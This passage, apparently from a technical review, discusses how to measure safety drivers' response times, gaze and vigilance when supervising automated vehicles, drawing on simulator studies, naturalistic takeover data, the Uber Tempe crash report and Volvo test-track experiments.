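Measuring latency from the start of the error works well in experiments, because the experimenter causes the failure and knows exactly when it began. On the road, engineers have to find the error in the logs afterwards, and the logs may not record it. Measuring from the error is still useful for working out how long a fault can go uncorrected, but it isn't a fair measure of the driver.

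Timing a driver's reaction from the moment an object becomes visible can mistake sensible waiting for slowness. A driver approaching a tollbooth can see it from far away and sensibly does nothing for several seconds. A safety driver spends most of a shift looking at objects like this, which the car then handles.

*Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts*, a Waymo paper by Engström, Liu and colleagues, instead starts timing at the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expected. For a safety driver, that evidence is often the car's failure to slow down. This method comes closest to measuring the driver's own performance, but someone has to decide what the driver expected. A driver who knows that the current software brakes late will become suspicious later than a newcomer, so the same failure could have two starting times. One way to avoid this is to assume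 the same expectation for every driver, such as comfortable braking at 3 m/s².

Some of the delay after a surprise may also be deliberate. According to *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026), drivers facing an oncoming vehicle see it, wait and then respond. The wait depends on the time left, their uncertainty and what the surroundings allow them to do. Waiting can be reasonable because the other vehicle may return to its lane. Similarly, a safety driver's own car may be about to brake.

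### Looming and accumulated evidence

An object fills more of a driver's view as they approach it, which researchers call looming. An object of width *W* at distance *s* fills a visual angle of about θ = *W*/*s* radians. If the gap closes at speed *c*, that angle grows at about *Wc*/*s*² radians per second. Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives *s*/*c*, which is time-to-collision. So although drivers cannot perceive the gap or closing speed directly, they could judge the time left from the image alone, without knowing the object's size.

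Looming is inversely proportional to the square of the distance, so it is very faint at first and then grows abruptly. For a stopped car 1.8 metres wide, approached at 20 metres per second, looming is 0.0036 radians per second at 100 metres, 0.023 at 40 metres and 0.09 at 20 metres. Engström and colleagues treat looming below 0.005 radians per second as invisible, which here means beyond about 85 metres. A driver may therefore see the stopped car clearly for a while before they can see that they are closing in on it.

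Evidence accumulation models describe how such a signal might lead to action. Evidence for braking builds up in the driver's mind, with some random variation, and the driver acts when the total reaches a boundary. In the common drift–diffusion version, the total *D* changes by

d*D* = *v* d*t* + σ d*W*,

where *v* is the rate at which evidence arrives and σ d*W* is random noise (this *W* is a standard random process, unrelated to the object's width). In braking models, *v* usually rises with looming. The same driver should therefore respond quickly when the gap closes fast and slowly when it closes gradually. The noise explains why one person responds at different times to identical events. Raising the boundary gives fewer false alarms but later responses, which is the trade-off a safety driver makes when deciding how long to trust the car.

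*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that applied accumulation models to drivers and pedestrians. In several comparisons, these models matched the timing of responses better than a fixed reaction time or a fixed looming threshold did, but they did not always beat other kinds of model. In Xue and colleagues' 2018 study of braking, they did better than looming thresholds but worse than a statistical regression. Most of the publications did not test their models on new data, and 23 of the 28 share an author with the review. There is fairly good evidence that response time depends on how fast a situation develops, but weaker evidence for any particular equation.

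The review left out takeovers from automation, but McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues studied them in *Modeling Driver Behavior During Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* (2021). They ran a simulator experiment on failures, with and without alerts, in a platoon (a line of automated vehicles following one another). Using these results and records of crashes and near-crashes, they found that models based on looming described drivers' responses better than traditional reaction-time models did.

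### A response-time model based on surprise

Engström and colleagues wanted a method for video of real traffic conflicts, where no experimenter controls the timing. Their annotators mark two moments in each recording. The first is the onset of surprising evidence, such as brake lights on a car that has a clear road ahead. The second is when the evidence becomes conclusive, which for rear-end conflicts is when looming reaches 0.05 radians per second. The interval between them is the ramp-up time. Response time runs from the first moment to the start of braking or steering.

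The researchers applied this method to 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from SHRP2, a US project that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers. The best-fitting line was

response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time.

The predicted response time is 0.63 seconds when the evidence becomes conclusive immediately and about 1.6 seconds when the evidence takes 2 seconds to build up. A traditional fixed estimate of 1.25 seconds is too long for the sudden event and too short for the gradual one.

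The researchers tested the formula by predicting average response times in four earlier simulator studies. The observed averages ranged from 1.04 to 3.16 seconds, and the formula explained 62% of the variation between them. Its largest error was for the slowest group, where it predicted 2.36 seconds and the observed average was 3.16. Four averages are too few for a strong test, and the correlation between ramp-up time and response time in the original 36 events was a moderate 0.55. The annotations also depend on the annotators' judgement of which brake lights would have surprised the driver.

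The researchers excluded drivers who were looking away or sleepy because they wanted a benchmark for an unimpaired driver with eyes on the conflict. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo uses this benchmark to judge its automated driving system in simulated conflicts. The researchers also excluded five of the 60 events because the driver never responded. The model therefore predicts when an attentive driver will respond, given that they do respond, but cannot predict how often a safety driver will miss a failure altogether.

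Applying the model to safety drivers also requires a broader definition of surprise, because their own vehicle can surprise them too. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) defines surprise as a violation of expectations about the outside world, such as another road user's behaviour.

The stopped-car example shows roughly how much this matters. A manual driver who assumes the car ahead is moving gets the first surprising evidence at 85 metres, when looming becomes visible. Looming reaches 0.05 radians per second at 27 metres, which makes the ramp-up time 2.9 seconds. The formula therefore predicts braking after 2.0 seconds, with 45 metres left. The driver then needs to brake at about 4.4 m/s².

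A safety driver who expects the car to brake comfortably has no reason for surprise until 67 metres remain. The ramp-up time is 2.0 seconds and the predicted latency is 1.6 seconds. The safety driver brakes with 35 metres left and needs a deceleration of about 5.7 m/s². Their latency is 0.4 seconds shorter than the manual driver's, yet they brake half a second later because their latency is measured from a later moment. The numbers are only illustrative, since the formula comes from manual driving and the 2.9-second ramp-up is longer than any in the data behind it. But they show why a study should report the time or distance left as well as the latency.

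### Experiments with silent failures

Drivers seem to brake later when they expect the automation to brake for them. In *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?* (Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2019), 49 people followed a van at 100 km/h in a moving-base simulator. They first drove with ordinary cruise control, which holds a set speed, so they had to brake whenever the van did. They then drove with adaptive cruise control, which normally brakes by itself. The van braked six times on each drive, and the adaptive system silently failed to respond the third and sixth times.

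Drivers braked significantly later during these failures than in the matching events with ordinary cruise control. They were slower in the first failure than in the second, presumably because the first had taught them to be careful. The drive with adaptive cruise control always came second, so fatigue may have contributed to the delay, although practice with the braking van should have made them faster.

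The researchers compared two explanations using the same accumulation model. In the first, drivers predict the looming they would see if the system were working, and only looming beyond that prediction counts as evidence for braking. In the second, supervising makes drivers less alert, so they accumulate all evidence more slowly. The second explanation fitted the data somewhat better, but it needed one more adjustable parameter. It also predicted a clearly shorter delay when the van braked harder, which the experiment did not confirm.

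Drivers' own accounts favour the first explanation. When asked what had alerted them, 27 of the 49 said the car had not handled the situation as they expected, for instance by braking. Both explanations could be partly right. Better knowledge of how the software brakes would help with the first, and shorter or more varied shifts would help with the second. Nine participants noticed no failure at all, so interviews after a drive will miss some failures.

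*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) reports the most detailed experiment on steering failures. Twenty volunteers supervised a simulated car on a bend at about 18 mph, with their hands resting loosely on the wheel. In every 15-second trial, the car's steering developed an error, and the volunteers pulled a paddle behind the wheel to take over. The researchers tested 28 versions of the failure. Without intervention, the car would have left the road after 2.2 seconds in the most severe version and after almost 20 seconds in the mildest.

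Drivers took longer to respond when the failure was milder. If *F* is the time in seconds the car would take to leave the road by itself, the average response time was roughly 0.64*F* − 0.33 seconds. Drivers therefore responded after about 1.1 seconds when they had 2.2 seconds available, and after about 2.7 seconds when they had 4.7. Both the response time and the remaining margin varied with *F*, as an accumulation model would predict. Variation between trials by the same person accounted for 61% of the spread in the model's predictions, compared with 35% for differences between people, so selecting the quickest drivers would remove only part of the risk.

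The car left the road in only nine trials (0.25%). But these volunteers knew that a failure was coming every few seconds, whereas a safety driver may wait hours or weeks for one. Mole and colleagues therefore used their statistical model to estimate the risk in harder conditions. With 2 seconds available, it predicted that 1.3% of failures would end with the car leaving the road, or 4.4% if the driver was also listening for target letters.

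They then considered a car that stops steering on an ordinary bend, leaving the driver about 1.6 seconds on a rural road or 2.7 seconds on a motorway. If drivers responded one second later than in the experiment, the car would leave the road in more than 75% of these failures. The extra second is an assumption based on how much slower people are at their first requested takeover than at later ones. Even so, the jump shows that the 0.25% figure is a poor guide to rare failures at higher speeds.

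In another simulator experiment, reported in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, all 32 drivers ended up in the oncoming lane when a Level 2 system reached its limits in a bend. Their steering reactions took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, partly because they first had to put their hands on the wheel. These reactions were not especially slow, so the difference from the 0.25% in the Leeds experiment by Mole and colleagues is probably due more to the time available than to the drivers. In a second scenario, the car braked hard for no reason, and 25 of the 32 drivers did not manage to override it with the accelerator. Half the participants had received the information about the system that a real car manual gives.

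A crash rate from an experiment therefore applies only to failures that give similarly prepared drivers a similar amount of time to respond. The rate also depends on whether drivers act on what they see, since some participants in test-track experiments have crashed while watching the hazard.

### Takeovers on real roads

Nobody can safely stage hundreds of silent failures in traffic, so researchers study takeovers that drivers initiate themselves. Yuhang Wang and Hao Zhou's *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* presents ADAS-TO, a collection of 16,446 clips from 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each clip covers the 10 seconds before and after a Level 2 system disengaged, and includes road video, pedal and steering inputs, and the car's measurements of the vehicle ahead. All the cars carried equipment running openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance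 program, but in about two-thirds of the clips the manufacturer's system was in control and openpilot only recorded data.

In most of the clips, the driver takes over for an ordinary reason, such as to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light. The researchers watched the videos, removed these clips and kept 6,206 takeovers in which the car continued along its lane or behind another vehicle. When team members relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, they agreed on only 79.4%.

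In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged. The median gap was only 0.08 seconds, partly because of how each car is built, since pressing the brake often switches the system off. The disengagement time is therefore usually a good approximation of when the driver first acted. It does not show when the driver noticed the problem, so the study provides no reaction times.

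The study's other main finding is that when the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead as the system disengaged, time-to-collision usually fell further afterward. In 78.5% of these 2,031 cases, the lowest time-to-collision in the five seconds after disengagement was below the lowest in the five seconds before. Across takeovers that involved braking, average time-to-collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

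This might suggest that drivers took over and made matters worse. A simple calculation shows why that doesn't follow.

### How delay increases the braking needed

Suppose a car is 30 metres behind a vehicle travelling at constant speed and is closing at 10 metres per second. The time-to-collision is 30/10 = 3 seconds. To avoid a crash, the driver must slow to the other vehicle's speed before the gap closes. For a closing speed *c* and a gap *s*, this requires a constant deceleration of at least *c*²/(2*s*). Each second of delay before braking shortens the gap by 10 metres.

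| Delay before braking | Gap left | Time-to-collision | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m | 3.0 s | 1.7 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 15 m | 1.5 s | 3.3 m/s² |
| 2.0 s | 10 m | 1.0 s | 5.0 m/s² |
| 2.5 s | 5 m | 0.5 s | 10 m/s² |

A driver who waits 1.5 seconds has to brake firmly instead of gently. After 2.5 seconds, braking needs about as much grip as tyres have on a dry road. If the car can brake at 8 m/s², the driver has about 2.4 seconds to start braking.

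Situations with the same time-to-collision can also require very different braking. The deceleration needed equals the closing speed divided by twice the time-to-collision. With 3 seconds left, a driver closing at 20 metres per second must brake at 3.3 m/s², twice as hard as one closing at 10 metres per second.

Time-to-collision keeps falling until the driver brakes hard enough that the closing speed *c* shrinks proportionally faster than the gap *s*. Wang and Zhou show that this requires a deceleration above *c*²/*s*, twice the minimum needed to avoid the crash. In the example, a driver who immediately brakes at a steady 2 m/s² avoids the other vehicle with 5 metres to spare, but time-to-collision still falls from 3.0 to 2.2 seconds over the first 2.8 seconds before it starts to rise.

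A lower minimum after disengagement is therefore normal, even in a good takeover. It is especially likely in the 2,031 cases, because Wang and Zhou selected them for still closing at that moment. Among all 3,827 takeovers with measurements before and after disengagement, 62.5% had a lower minimum afterward. The finding does show that the danger usually continues after the switch to manual control, so an assessment that stops at disengagement will often miss the worst moment.

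Some takeovers left very little margin before a collision. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical cases, 323 of which involved rapid closing on a vehicle ahead. In those 323 cases, the lowest time-to-collision after takeover had a median of 2.5 seconds and fell below 2 seconds 40% of the time. In 97 of them, the video showed a vehicle that the recorded data had missed, registered late or described inconsistently. These may be silent failures, but the recordings cannot show whether the manufacturer's controller made the same errors.

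The study also tested an idea close to the surprise model. Wang and Zhou fitted a braking rule to what drivers did after takeovers, then used it to simulate what a human would have done in each second beforehand. They measured looming as closing speed divided by gap, and called the difference between the actual and simulated values "excess looming". Across 1,887 approaches, 308 of which ended in disengagement, each 0.01-per-second increase in excess looming raised the odds of disengagement in the next quarter-second by about 20%.

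This fits the idea that drivers step in when the car fails to brake as they would. But the addition only slightly improved a model that already included ordinary looming and closing speed. The model's score for distinguishing intervals that ended in disengagement rose from 0.756 to 0.765, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A more basic limit is that ADAS-TO, like any record of interventions, contains only takeovers that happened. The data therefore cannot be used to estimate how often drivers fail to intervene when they should, and the timings leave out the drivers who responded worst, those who never took over. The clips also cannot show whether the car would have braked by itself a moment later, and they do not always show why the driver took over.

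The drivers were also not professional safety drivers, and their cars ran different software from an autonomous prototype. To estimate how often safety drivers miss silent failures, a developer would need continuous recordings from its own fleet, including every case where the driver should have intervened but didn't.

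## Measuring where drivers look and what they understand

A driver who takes over late may have been looking elsewhere, or may have watched the problem develop without realising that they had to act. Takeover latency cannot distinguish these cases. Driver-facing cameras can detect long looks away from the road, but they reveal much less about what the driver understands.

### From camera image to gaze direction

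A driver monitoring system usually has an infrared camera on the steering column or dashboard, with infrared lamps so that it works in the dark. Software finds the driver's face and marks landmarks such as the corners of the eyes. It compares their positions with a three-dimensional model of a face to calculate which way the head is pointing. To estimate gaze, it also needs the direction of the eyes within the head, which it can work out from the pupil and the lamps' reflections on the eye. It then extends a line from the eyes and assigns it to a region, such as the road ahead, a mirror or the centre console. The same images can show how far the eyelids have closed, which is a sign of drowsiness.

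An error of 5 degrees in the measured gaze angle shifts the estimated gaze point by about 6 centimetres on a screen 70 centimetres away, but by 2.6 metres on the road 30 metres ahead. A camera can therefore be used to determine whether a driver is looking at the road or at their lap more reliably than which of two pedestrians they are watching.

Miller, Herbers and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Methods to Measure Attentiveness through Driver Monitoring*, checked one driver monitoring system against frame-by-frame human labels of 2,082 ten-second video clips. The system was fairly accurate when drivers looked ahead, but less reliable at telling whether an off-road glance was to somewhere that matters for driving, such as a mirror. Seeing Machines, which makes these systems, also describes this distinction as difficult in *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026).

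Miller and colleagues then looked for causes in the clips where the system and the human labels disagreed most. The steering wheel blocked the camera during turns in 33% of them. An arm or hand probably caused the disagreement in 28%, and the driver's seating position in 5%. In more than half of the remaining clips, the driver wore glasses or sunglasses. These percentages cover only the worst clips, so they aren't overall error rates, but they suggest that the camera is most likely to lose the driver's face while the car is turning, when a safety driver may have the most to check.

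Frames in which the camera loses the driver's face can also bias the results. Suppose the camera loses the face in 20% of frames because the driver has turned towards the passenger seat, and 10% of the remaining frames show the driver looking away from the road. Software that ignores the frames without a face will report that the driver looked away in 10% of frames, when the true share is 28%.

Research studies can avoid some of these problems by choosing their participants. Kircher, Ahlstrom and Kircher recruited only drivers without glasses, beards or heavy mascara for the field test of distraction warnings in *Comparison of Two Eye-Gaze Based Real-Time Driver Distraction Detection Algorithms*. A company monitoring its own safety drivers has to handle all three.

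### Turning glances into a score

A glance lasts from the moment the driver's gaze moves towards a target until it moves away. The simplest summary of a drive is the share of time the driver spends looking off the road. A related measure, percent road centre, is the share of gaze within about 8 degrees of the centre of the road, often calculated over one minute. Kircher and colleagues cite values of 70–80% for ordinary driving on real roads. A very high value can indicate distraction, because people who are deep in thought tend to stare straight ahead. One algorithm treats a value below 58% as visual distraction and a value above 92% as a sign that the driver is thinking about something else.

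Averages can hide the long glances that matter most, so researchers also report the longest glance and the share of glances above some limit, usually 2 seconds. Seeing Machines associates longer glances at things unrelated to driving with a doubled crash risk. The research behind this figure counted the total time drivers looked off the road. According to a review for the European Commission, the threshold was more than 2 seconds within a six-second window, which several short glances could also reach. The data came from people driving manually, so the doubling may not apply to a car that steers itself while the driver looks away.

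AttenD, an algorithm from the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute, catches both single long glances and clusters of short ones. It keeps a buffer, *B*, which starts at its maximum of 2 seconds. Over each short interval Δ*t*, the buffer changes as follows:

- eyes on the road: *B* becomes min(2, *B* + Δ*t*)
- eyes elsewhere: *B* becomes max(0, *B* − Δ*t*)

The buffer starts to refill 0.1 seconds after the driver looks back at the road, to allow for refocusing. A glance at the speedometer or a mirror does not drain it for the first second. When *B* reaches zero, AttenD classes the driver as distracted. It then issues a warning if the car is travelling above 50 km/h and the driver is not signalling, braking or steering sharply.

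The three hypothetical drivers below each spend 6 of 30 seconds looking away from the road.

| Pattern of glances | Share off road | Longest glance | Lowest AttenD buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six 1-second glances, 4 seconds apart | 20% | 1 s | 1.0 s |
| Six 1-second glances, 0.4 seconds apart | 20% | 1 s | 0 (during the third glance) |
| One 6-second glance | 20% | 6 s | 0 (after 2 seconds) |

The share off the road treats all three drivers alike. The longest glance identifies only the third, while AttenD identifies the second as well.

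In the field test, seven drivers used a car with AttenD for about ten days without warnings and then for three weeks with them. The drivers triggered an average of 564 warnings over 4,350 kilometres, or about one every 8 kilometres, including "silent" warnings that the car recorded in the first phase but did not give. Percent road centre was around 70% when AttenD classed drivers as fully attentive, and it was lowest at about the time the buffer ran out. This agreement is weak evidence that either measure captures attention, since both used data from the same eye tracker. Kircher and colleagues acknowledged that there is no generally accepted "ground truth" for distraction to test the measures against. They also found that drivers looked back at the road no faster when the seat vibrated to warn them than when it didn't.

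*Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance* (2024) notes that the basic form of AttenD does not account for traffic. Looking away for 2 seconds empties the buffer whether the driver is on a clear motorway or beside a school. Miller and colleagues tested a similar algorithm and found that it made much larger errors below 25 mph, when drivers have good reasons to look around. *Survey and Synthesis of State of the Art in Driver Monitoring* describes a later algorithm that keeps a separate buffer for each place the driver should check. For instance, approaching a slip road adds a requirement to check the mirrors and side windows, and neglecting any one of them counts as inattention.

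Even with perfect tracking, a gaze score is only indirect evidence of what the driver has noticed. Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues (2021) stress in *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research* that an eye tracker objectively measures only the direction of gaze. A driver can notice movement in peripheral vision without looking at it, or look directly at something without taking it in.

### Hands on the wheel

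Some Level 2 cars check for a driver by measuring torque, or twisting force, on the steering wheel. The method needs only a sensor in the steering system and works in the dark or when the driver wears sunglasses. But torque is only indirect evidence of attention. A watchful driver whose hands rest evenly on the wheel may apply almost none, while someone watching a film can pass the check by resting one hand on the rim. A touch-sensitive wheel would detect the watchful driver's hands, but the film viewer would still pass.

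Torque is even less suitable for some safety drivers. Uber told its test operators to hover their hands above the wheel, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the Tempe crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). An operator who did this would register no torque.

Hand position may be a useful measure of readiness, since reaching for the wheel takes time. But it does not show whether the driver knows they need to steer.

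### Matching gaze to the traffic

In *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation* (2023), Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues tried to measure whether safety drivers look at the people and vehicles around them. Seven participants took turns acting as safety driver on an urban route in Sydney, for 25 laps in total.

An infrared camera filmed the driver, and software used four facial landmarks (the outer corners of the eyes and the angles of the jaw) to estimate how far the head had turned left or right. The car's cameras and lidar, a laser range sensor, located vehicles and pedestrians up to 15 metres ahead and 10 metres to either side. The researchers compared the direction the driver's head faced with the direction of each object. An object in a narrow central region of the driver's view counted as fully observed, and one in the region next to it counted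 as half observed.

The researchers focused on a busy T-junction. They calculated the percentages of detected vehicles and pedestrians that the driver observed on each lap, then sorted the laps using k-means clustering, which groups similar cases. The clustering produced 15 laps with "regular" attention and 10 with "low" attention. The driver observed 29% of vehicle detections and 75% of pedestrian detections in one regular lap, compared with 6% and 58% in one low lap.

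All seven drivers had regular attention on their first lap, but four had low attention on the second and three on the third. Gerling Konrad and colleagues interpret this as automation complacency and as support for their measure. The evidence for both claims is weak. K-means divides data into as many groups as the researcher requests, so it would have produced a "low" group even if every driver had been attentive. The study had no independent measure of attention, such as eye tracking or questions about what drivers had seen. One driver, who completed seven laps, accounts for five of the ten low laps. Drivers may also have turned their heads less because they had learned the junction, or because they had stopped looking at parked cars, which the score counts like any other vehicle.

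The method also has two limitations that matter for safety. It does not measure whether the head is tilted up or down, so a driver looking straight down at a phone could score the same as one watching the road. It also does not track the eyes, which can turn about 15 degrees before the head has to follow. A driver whose head faces forward could therefore be looking at something 15 metres ahead and up to about 4 metres to either side.

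Most importantly, the score includes only objects the car has detected. If the software misses a pedestrian, the driver's score is the same whether or not the driver sees that pedestrian. A developer could fix this by having people label the road users in recorded video, but labeling would be too slow for live warnings.

### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, with one operator in the driver's seat. A camera in the car faced the operator, so the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could compare where she looked with what the software was doing.

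| Time before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 19 min 25 s | Alerts her that it is disengaging | Takes control 3 seconds later; soon switches the automation back on |
| 6 s | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian but classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2–1.5 s | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
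| 1.2 s | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for 1 second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Switches off as she takes over | Starts to steer left |

The operator first braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software could not predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was moving into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent sudden braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to step in during that time. But the car did not alert the operator when the delay began, so for most of the approach this was a silent failure.

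The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked there 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds. Her longest glance of the trip lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the same stretch of road, 23.5 minutes before the crash.

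The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Dashcam video shows the pedestrian only in the last 2 seconds, but investigators who visited at the same time of night could see much farther than the video suggests. They estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond, depending on whether she noticed the pedestrian immediately or only after the car left a curve 3.9 seconds before impact.

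Even this estimate looks low, because the NTSB seems to have subtracted the full 2.1 seconds that the car needed to stop. At the deceleration police measured, stopping from 44 mph takes about 21 metres, which the car would have covered in 1.1 seconds at constant speed. Subtracting only those 1.1 seconds would give an operator who noticed the pedestrian after the curve nearly 3 seconds to start braking hard, rather than 2.

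Measuring takeover latency would not have identified this operator as a risk. She responded to the earlier alert within 3 seconds, close to the average in takeover experiments. In the crash, she started steering about 1 second after looking up, which is fast, but she looked up too late for that to help.

The share of time spent looking off the road is not a clear warning either. Ordinary drivers look outside the road centre 20–30% of the time, though much of that is at mirrors and other traffic. Her 34% counts only looks down at the console. The 26.5-second glance is much harder to excuse. AttenD would have reached zero no later than 2 seconds into her last glance, or 4 seconds before impact. A warning then might have given her enough time to brake if it made her look up.

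Uber had video that could have revealed the problem, but supervisors rarely watched it. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had no disciplinary record and had received a performance award. When managers checked operators' videos between April 2017 and February 2018, usually after someone had reported a possible violation, they caught 18 people breaking the phone policy. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped assigning each car a second person, who might have noticed the phone.

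The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. It also called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That is plausible after 73 uneventful trips, but gaze data cannot show why someone looks away. She had put the phone in place before the drive began, so her attention did not simply fade over the next 39 minutes. Her own account does not explain it either. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its log showed that she hadn't.

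### Watching the hazard and still crashing

Keeping drivers' eyes on the road would prevent crashes like the one in Tempe, but a driver who is watching the road may still not act. Researchers at Volvo Cars demonstrated this in three test-track experiments with 106 employees, none of whom were test drivers or developed automation. Each supervised a car that followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. After half an hour, the vehicle ahead swerved to reveal either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag in the lane, about 3 seconds ahead of the test car.

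| Experiment | Preparation | Did the car brake by itself? | Drivers who hit the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief instructions | Yes | – |
| 2 | Written manual; reminders to watch the road | No | 5 of 16 |
| 3 | Training on the car's limits; reminders to watch the road; half also reminded to hold the wheel | No | 16 of 60 |

In the first experiment, 11 of the 30 drivers looked away for more than 8 seconds at least once. The longest glance lasted 39.6 seconds, and one driver was asleep when the object appeared. Only one driver steered before the car braked. But the car braked 1 second after the object came into full view, so the experiment cannot show how many would have responded in time.

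The reminders were effective at keeping drivers' eyes on the road. Nobody in the second experiment looked away for more than 8 seconds. Between 15 and 10 seconds before reaching the object, drivers were looking ahead 93% of the time in the second and third experiments combined, compared with 76% in the first. Yet 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed into an object they had seen.

Where drivers looked still made some difference. In the third experiment, 38% of those who crashed had looked away from the road at some point in the last 5 seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the object. In the second, though, all five drivers who crashed had watched the road throughout that time.

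Nine of the 30 drivers reminded to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who got no reminders. Of the nine who crashed despite the reminders, seven had their hands on the wheel beforehand. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit from the reminders, but having hands on the wheel and eyes on the road was clearly not enough to prevent crashes.

The researchers attribute the crashes to an expectation mismatch, in which the driver expects the car to handle a situation that it will not. One driver described being about to steer around the bag, then deciding the car would do it. Eleven of the 16 drivers who crashed in the third experiment said they realised too late that they needed to act.

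Drivers had little time to see whether the car would respond. At 70 km/h, an object 3 seconds away is 58 metres ahead. Braking at a comfortable 3 m/s² takes 63 metres, so a working car would have had to start slowing almost immediately. A driver braking hard, at 8 m/s², had to start within about 1.8 seconds to stop in time. Drivers who first waited for the car to respond used up much of that time, though they could have started steering around the object slightly later than braking.

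Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car's ability to handle the situation at about 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who did not. They gave these ratings after the event, so those who had just failed to act may have exaggerated their trust to explain why. Seeing the car fail once did not reliably correct drivers' expectations. In the second experiment, the car had drifted out of its lane 15 minutes earlier. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing about the drift, and five later hit the bag.

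The 28% figure can't be used to predict how often professional safety drivers would crash on public roads. The participants knew they were in a trial with a backup safety driver aboard, and some assumed that hitting the object would be harmless. Two of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had deliberately chosen not to intervene. The contrast with Pipkorn's track experiment is still useful, because every driver there avoided a stationary object after an alert signalled that they had to take over because the car would not deal with it.

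### Measuring what the driver understands

Psychologists call a person's grasp of what is happening around them situation awareness. Mica Endsley's widely used definition has three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. A safety driver might see a stationary car, understand that it is blocking the lane and still wrongly predict that the automation will brake. Many of the Volvo drivers seem to have failed at prediction.

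Researchers have several ways to measure situation awareness:

| Method | What the researcher does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze probe | Pauses a simulation, blanks the screen and asks what was there and what would happen next | Interrupts the task and tests memory; impossible in traffic |
| Live probe | Asks short questions during the drive and times the answers | Distracts the driver or hints at what to watch |
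| Self-rating | Asks drivers how well they understood the situation | People cannot rate what they failed to notice |
| Thinking aloud | Records what drivers say as they watch | Drivers leave out much of what they notice |
| Behaviour | Infers awareness from gaze or from the response to a staged event | The same behaviour can have different causes |

Thinking aloud suits safety drivers, since some already comment on the car's behaviour as part of their job, but what they leave unsaid is hard to interpret. *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* compared what people said about driving videos with and without a rear-view image. Some participants seemed to use the rear view to predict what a following car would do, yet the transcripts showed no clear overall effect. The image may have added little to participants' understanding, or they may have used it without mentioning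 it.

Less aware drivers can also react faster. *Driver Take-Over Behaviour Study Based on Gaze Focalization and Vehicle Data* reports a simulator experiment in which drivers who had been focused on the road had an "awareness ratio" of 0.61 during takeover, compared with 0.29 for those who had been using a phone. The phone users still braked slightly sooner, after 1.69 seconds rather than 2.01.

For safety drivers, a more direct test would be to ask what the car is about to do. A supervisor could pause a recording or simulation as the car approaches a hazard, ask the driver whether it will brake in time, and compare the answer with what it did. If the car handles 98 of 100 hazards correctly, a driver who always expects it to cope will be right 98% of the time but miss both failures. A useful score would therefore separate how often drivers predict the failures from how often they wrongly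 expect one. Because real failures are rare, most test cases would have to come from simulation or a library of past errors. Drivers who know they are being tested will probably also be more suspicious of the car than on an ordinary shift.

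## Measuring vigilance, fatigue and boredom during a drive

A safety driver who watches the road closely at the start of a shift may no longer do so an hour later. Vigilance is the ability to monitor one's surroundings and detect rare but critical events, and psychologists call its decline with time spent watching the "vigilance decrement". Real failures are too rare for a developer to track this decline by counting how many a driver misses, so researchers stage frequent artificial hazards in a laboratory, or look for signs of the decline in the driver's eyes, reactions, heartbeat or mood.

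### From radar operators to automated cars

In 1943, the British Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025). Mackworth built a test in which a pointer moved round a blank dial one step per second. The pointer skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or on 1% of its steps, and participants had to report each skip (Shalev, *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*).

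Participants missed many more skips after the first half hour, and their performance stayed low for the rest of a two-hour session. A half-hour break restored it fully. Some participants also had to listen for a telephone, which worsened their overall performance. The only call came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder, and their detection rate rose sharply. Another group had a second display showing an aircraft that would enter a "danger zone" after an hour, when they should expect more signals, but this warning had no effect.

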